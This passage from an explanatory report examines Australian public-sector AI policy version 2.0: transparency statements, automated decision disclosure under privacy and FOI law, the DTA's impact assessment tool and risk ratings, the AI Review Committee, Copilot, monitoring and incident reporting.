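An agency may not have to tell the public whether it has met version 2.0's new duties for individual uses. The standard requires an "overview" of compliance with the policy's requirements, which now include those duties, so the natural reading is that the overview should cover each duty once it takes effect. Weatherall and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that agencies need not report on the new duties, because the standard did not mention any of them. Even if agencies must cover them, the standard requires only an overview, so one sentence claiming to comply would probably be enough.

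Some agencies have gone well beyond that. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, the corporate regulator describes its register, use case owners, impact assessments and reporting of high-risk uses to the DTA. The Department of Social Services' table of finished and unfinished items is even more useful because it shows what is missing. If the DTA asked every agency for such a table, the public could see how many had met the December deadline.

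### Automated decisions and the privacy law

The privacy duty that begins on 10 December has a different scope. It applies when an organisation uses a computer program and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or when a program contributes substantially and directly to such decisions (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). The organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information involved and the types of decisions.

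The privacy duty is broader than the AI policy in that it covers any computer program. A formula that calculates a welfare payment counts even if it is not AI, whereas the Tax Office, for example, excludes rules-based analytics from its AI transparency statement. The duty is also narrower, since it leaves out AI that uses no personal information or has no significant effect on anyone. Its boundaries are still uncertain, and the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), published in May, sought views on hard cases such as generative AI with human oversight.

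Agencies have a poor record of disclosing automated decisions. The Freedom of Information Act already requires them to publish the information they use in making decisions that affect the public, and the Information Commissioner considers that this includes the use of automation. In October 2025 the commissioner's office (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making: the Tax Office, Services Australia, Veterans' Affairs and the health department. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

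The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. The reviewers found outside evidence of use at only two of the 19.

An AI transparency statement can leave a false impression. One regulator, which the review does not name, had stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The reviewers then found that its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still have been accurate, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. But someone who read the statement to find out whether a computer was making decisions about them would probably have reached the wrong conclusion.

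The commissioner recommended that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples, and proposed mentioning automated decision-making explicitly in the freedom of information guidelines. In its response, the Department of Education supported transparency but asked that any extra administrative burden be appropriate and well targeted. The request is fair, but agencies will have to gather much of the same information for their privacy policies anyway.

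## Which uses of AI must be assessed, and how

Version 2.0 of the policy requires agencies to assess many of their uses of AI for possible effects on the public. The method comes from the pilot assurance framework, a draft assessment that the AI in Government Taskforce wrote and 21 volunteer agencies tested from September to November 2024.

### What the pilot found

The draft had 11 sections. In the first three, an official described the use and its expected benefits, and rated its main risks. If every risk was low, the official could ask an executive to approve the use without completing the rest. If any risk was medium or high, the official also completed the other eight sections, which covered how the agency would meet Australia's AI Ethics Principles, including how it would measure fairness and protect privacy.

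The DTA interviewed participants during and after the pilot, and asked them to complete a survey after each assessment. It published the results a year later, in November 2025, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Sixteen agencies had returned 23 surveys:

- 57 per cent rated the process four out of five for usefulness, and none gave it five.
- About 70 per cent found the questions clear, and almost 90 per cent found the guidance helpful.
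- About two-thirds said the process helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed.
- 41 per cent said it led them to change their project.
- 43 per cent named the risk ratings as a particular challenge.

Most respondents filled in the form within five working days, but one assessment took more than 20 days and involved more than 20 officials. Legal review was the worst obstacle. Agencies' lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were signing off, usually needed several weeks, and in some cases would have had to hire outside lawyers.

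The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) counted 43 assessments in the pilot. Twenty-two ended after the first three sections and 14 went further, though none of the 14 got through legal review. Agencies did not say how far the other seven went. Only two uses were rated high-risk. The DTA was studying how easy the form was to use, not whether the ratings were right, and it acknowledges that some officials may have rated risky uses as low because they knew too little about AI. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that officials can assess simple uses this way, but only weak evidence that the process catches dangerous ones.

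The DTA recommended making assessments mandatory, with some flexibility for agencies that already had their own processes. It also recommended clearer risk questions and a more workable legal step. Based on only two high-risk uses, it found no strong evidence for a central body to oversee such uses. The APS AI Plan had promised such a body days before the report came out.

### From the pilot framework to the impact assessment tool

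In December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published a revised version, renamed the AI impact assessment tool. The new name is meant to make clear that the tool adds to an agency's existing risk management and does not replace it (DTA, 2025).

The most important change is that officials now start by rating inherent risk, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines as the risk with only existing or standard controls in place. They rate residual risk, the risk that remains after new safeguards, at the end of the full assessment. In the pilot, officials rated each risk after allowing for planned safeguards, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at the same time.

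The current guidance closes a loophole in the Digital Transformation Agency's pilot guidance, *3. Threshold assessment*, which let officials skip the full assessment by adding safeguards until a medium rating fell to low. Officials who want to avoid the full assessment must now change what the system does or how widely the agency uses it, or abandon the idea.

The assessment tool has 12 sections, and assessments of low-risk uses end after the fourth. In the legal section, agencies now state which laws apply and whether they have sought legal advice. An agency may use its own process instead of the tool, as long as that process covers everything in the tool and does not produce lower risk ratings than the tool would.

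### Is it AI, and is it still an experiment?

For example, an agency that pays benefits might want a language model to summarise each claim, including any medical reports, for the official who decides it.

The summariser is clearly AI under the OECD definition, but other systems are harder to classify. The Tax Office excludes rules-based analytics, which is reasonable for a formula that officials wrote themselves but less convincing for a rule derived from data. For example, analysts might train a model on past audits, find that people in certain jobs often overclaim, and code that finding into ordinary software as a fixed rule. The software would only apply a rule, but it would still carry any bias in the old audits. A trained model that has stopped learning should still count as AI, because the definition allows for systems that do not adapt after release, but the copied rule could go unassessed.

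The policy also exempts early experiments if they do not commit the agency to the use, risk harming anyone or add privacy or security risks. Testing the summariser on made-up claims would qualify, but testing it on real medical reports probably would not. The Department of Veterans' Affairs faced a similar question with its planned "Claims Document Reader", which the APS AI Tracker describes as a voluntary proof of concept that leaves decisions to trained staff. Asking veterans for consent reduces the privacy problem, but the department would still have to protect the documents they submit.

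The exemption is wider than it was in the pilot, when the Digital Transformation Agency denied it to experiments that used significant resources or whose outputs would form the basis of policy advice, services or regulatory decisions. Version 2.0 drops both conditions.

### The five criteria

An AI use that is past the experimental stage is in scope if it meets any of the five criteria in Appendix C of the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency publishes Appendix C on the same page as *Appendix A*.

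| Criterion | Does the claim summariser meet it? |
|---|---|
| The use, misuse or failure of the AI could do more than insignificant harm | Yes. A summary that leaves out a medical report could lead to a wrong refusal. |
| The AI will materially influence administrative decisions | Yes. The official will rely on its analysis of the claim. |
| The public may interact directly with the AI, or it may significantly affect them, without human review | No, if the official properly reviews each summary. |
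| The AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information | Yes |
| The DTA has directed that the use is of elevated risk | No |

The summariser meets three criteria. The third is less clear than it looks, because an official who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. This doesn't affect the result here, since the summariser also meets the other two, but it could matter for a system that meets no other criterion.

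The policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and web searches with AI features. It lists areas where agencies should consider AI uses especially carefully, including recruitment, policing, health and education, but a use in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk.

The pilot covered any project that would cost more than $10 million over its life. Version 2.0 drops that test and adds the one about personal and classified information. The new test is a better guide to harm, since a system's cost doesn't show whether it is harmless or handles sensitive data such as medical records.

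Agencies must document this check for every new use, including uses they decide are out of scope. But the register they share with the DTA covers only in-scope uses, so the DTA would not learn from it that an agency had wrongly left one out.

### Rating the risk

The official next rates eight risks: poorer access to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, loss of privacy, two kinds of security problem, and damage to public confidence. Each rating depends on how likely the problem is and how serious it would be. The current tool has its own matrix. The table below rearranges the matrix from version 1.1, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, to show how likely each level of harm must be to receive each rating. The ratings in the example use the version 1.1 matrix.

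| Harm | Rates low if | Rates medium if | Rates high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | Never |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain | Never |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Major | Never | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain |
| Severe | Never | Rare | Unlikely, possible, likely or almost certain |

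Suppose the agency thinks it "possible" that the summariser will leave out evidence and mislead an official. If the agency uses the tool only for a small travel subsidy, the harm might be "moderate", which the guidance describes as noticeable negative effects on the public, and the rating is medium. If the agency uses it for disability pensions, a wrong refusal could cause distress and lasting damage, which the guidance calls "major". The rating is then high, although the software and the chance of a mistake are the same.

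The overall rating is the highest of the eight ratings, and officials who are unsure between two ratings should choose the higher. Few in-scope uses would rate low under this matrix, because even a minor harm rates medium if it is "possible".

The descriptions of harm are less helpful when a mistake ruins one person's life, because they depend heavily on how many people a failure affects and how much criticism follows. The "minor" category includes limited discrimination against a small number of people, on the assumption that the agency will correct it before it does much damage. That assumption is wrong for a claimant who loses their home before anyone notices the mistake. The DTA presents the descriptions as illustrations, so officials can choose a higher rating, but an inexperienced official may not think to do so.

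It is also unclear how far an agency should lower its risk rating because an official makes the decision. Officials already decide claims, so the agency could count their judgement as an existing control and lower the inherent rating. That would probably understate the risk, because officials who read summaries all day may stop checking the documents. A rule requiring them to read every medical report would be a new safeguard, so it could lower only the residual rating.

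### What each rating requires

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets duties according to inherent risk, so an agency cannot avoid the high-risk duties by adding safeguards.

| Inherent risk | Before deployment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An approving officer endorses the assessment, which ends after section 4 | Monitor the use and update the assessment after material changes |
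| Medium | Complete the full assessment, apply the agreed safeguards and consider oversight by a board or senior executive | As for low risk |
| High | As for medium risk, but oversight is compulsory, and the agency's accountable official must receive a report | As for low risk, plus a review at least every 12 months |

In the full assessment, the agency would explain how it had tested the summariser, whether it planned a trial, and how it would train officials to recognise and overrule bad summaries. It would also explain how claimants could challenge a decision. The guidance advises agencies to have someone who can answer questions in court about the AI's role in the decision.

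Once an agency decides to deploy a high-risk use, its accountable official must also notify the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA says the notification should cover the type of AI, its purpose, the reasons for the rating and any sensitivities. The agency is not asking for approval and does not have to wait for a reply. The accountable official must also notify the DTA if an existing use becomes high-risk or stops being high-risk.

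The policy does not require anyone to publish these notifications, so the public depends on what agencies and auditors disclose. The Department of Social Services' progress table and the audit of IP Australia show how far the two agencies have got with their assessments, but not how many uses they rated as high-risk.

### The AI Review Committee

The APS AI Plan seemed to promise closer scrutiny. In November 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that high-risk uses would go to a new AI Review Committee. The agency's *Appendix A*, which lists the plan's deliverables, proposed that the committee meet every six weeks, starting with one or two projects and eventually reviewing all high-risk cases.

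The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the AI Review Committee on 22 June 2026. According to its *About the AI Review Committee*, the committee gives non-binding advice before deployment on uses with a high residual risk, and on others that agencies consider highly sensitive, novel or complex. Agencies remain responsible for the decision.

Whether a use must go to the committee depends on its residual rating, which measures the risk left after safeguards are applied. If the benefits agency rated the pension summariser high, then told officials to read every medical report and lowered the residual rating to medium, the committee would not need to see it. The agency that wants to use the system therefore also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Limiting the committee to the riskiest cases saves its members' time, but reviewing a sample of the uses that agencies had downgraded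 would show whether agencies judge their own safeguards too leniently.

### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft Copilot is hard to assess because staff can create a new use by typing a request. An official who normally uses it for meeting notes could paste in a benefit claim and ask for a summary. There would be no purchase or design stage to prompt an assessment.

If an agency treats Copilot as one use and governs it according to its riskiest application, one team's pension summaries could subject the whole tool to oversight by a board, a yearly review and notification to the DTA. This is the more cautious approach only if the agency knows which application is riskiest. An agency that treats each use separately can assess the pension summaries closely and spend little time on meeting notes, but it relies on staff to recognise when they have started a new use. Approving a fixed list of uses, as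 Social Services does, makes new ones easier to recognise.

The criterion on personal information, which covers AI "designed to use" such information, is also hard to apply to Copilot. Microsoft designed Copilot for office documents in general, many of which contain personal details, so an agency could argue that the criterion applies or that it doesn't. Treating Copilot as in scope is safer, because the risk to privacy depends on the information it processes, not on what it was designed for.

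### Monitoring and reassessment

Agencies must regularly monitor every in-scope use after deployment, but the policy sets a minimum interval only for high-risk uses. According to the guidance, a system can get worse when its input changes. If the benefits agency redesigned its claim form, for example, the summariser might start to miss details it used to catch. Agencies should also be ready to switch a system off quickly if they find a problem they cannot fix.

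An agency must check and update its assessment when the scope, usage or operation of a system changes materially. Extending the summariser from travel subsidies to disability pensions would clearly count. It is less clear whether a supplier's update to the underlying model counts. Agencies "should" monitor changes they did not initiate, and could use contracts to make suppliers tell them about updates. An update can change what a summary leaves out, so it seems wise to treat it as material until the agency has tested it. The pilot provides no evidence on how well reassessment works, because none of the uses changed enough during those three months to need it.

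The DTA's AI technical standard has more detailed advice on designing, testing and running AI systems. GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* (2025) reported the standard's release in an August 2025 article. The policy strongly recommends the standard but does not make it mandatory. Agencies must record in their registers whether they have applied it fully, partially or not at all to each use, so the DTA will be able to see how many follow it.

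### When something goes wrong

The policy adapts its definition of an AI incident from an OECD draft. An incident is an event in which an agency's development or use of AI, or a malfunction, leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or harm from a breach of legal obligations
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

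This definition leaves out near misses. If the summariser omitted a medical report and the official noticed in time, this would not count as an incident, even though a colleague might miss the same error the next day. It could also be unclear whether a wrongly refused pension counts, because lost income is not on the list. It would count if the refusal caused harm by breaching the agency's legal obligations. Agencies may add their own kinds of incident, and one that pays benefits would do well to add near misses and wrongful refusals.

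The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Preparedness and operations* requires each agency to have, by December 2026, a way for staff to report incidents and other safety concerns, which could include near misses, and suitable ways for the public to report concerns. Agencies must handle incidents in line with their existing process for technology failures, and a governance body or senior executive must oversee the repair. The requirements do not oblige agencies to tell the DTA or the people affected, although other laws, such as privacy law, may do so. The AI Review Committee can examine how an agency handled a serious incident, but only after the agency has finished responding to it.
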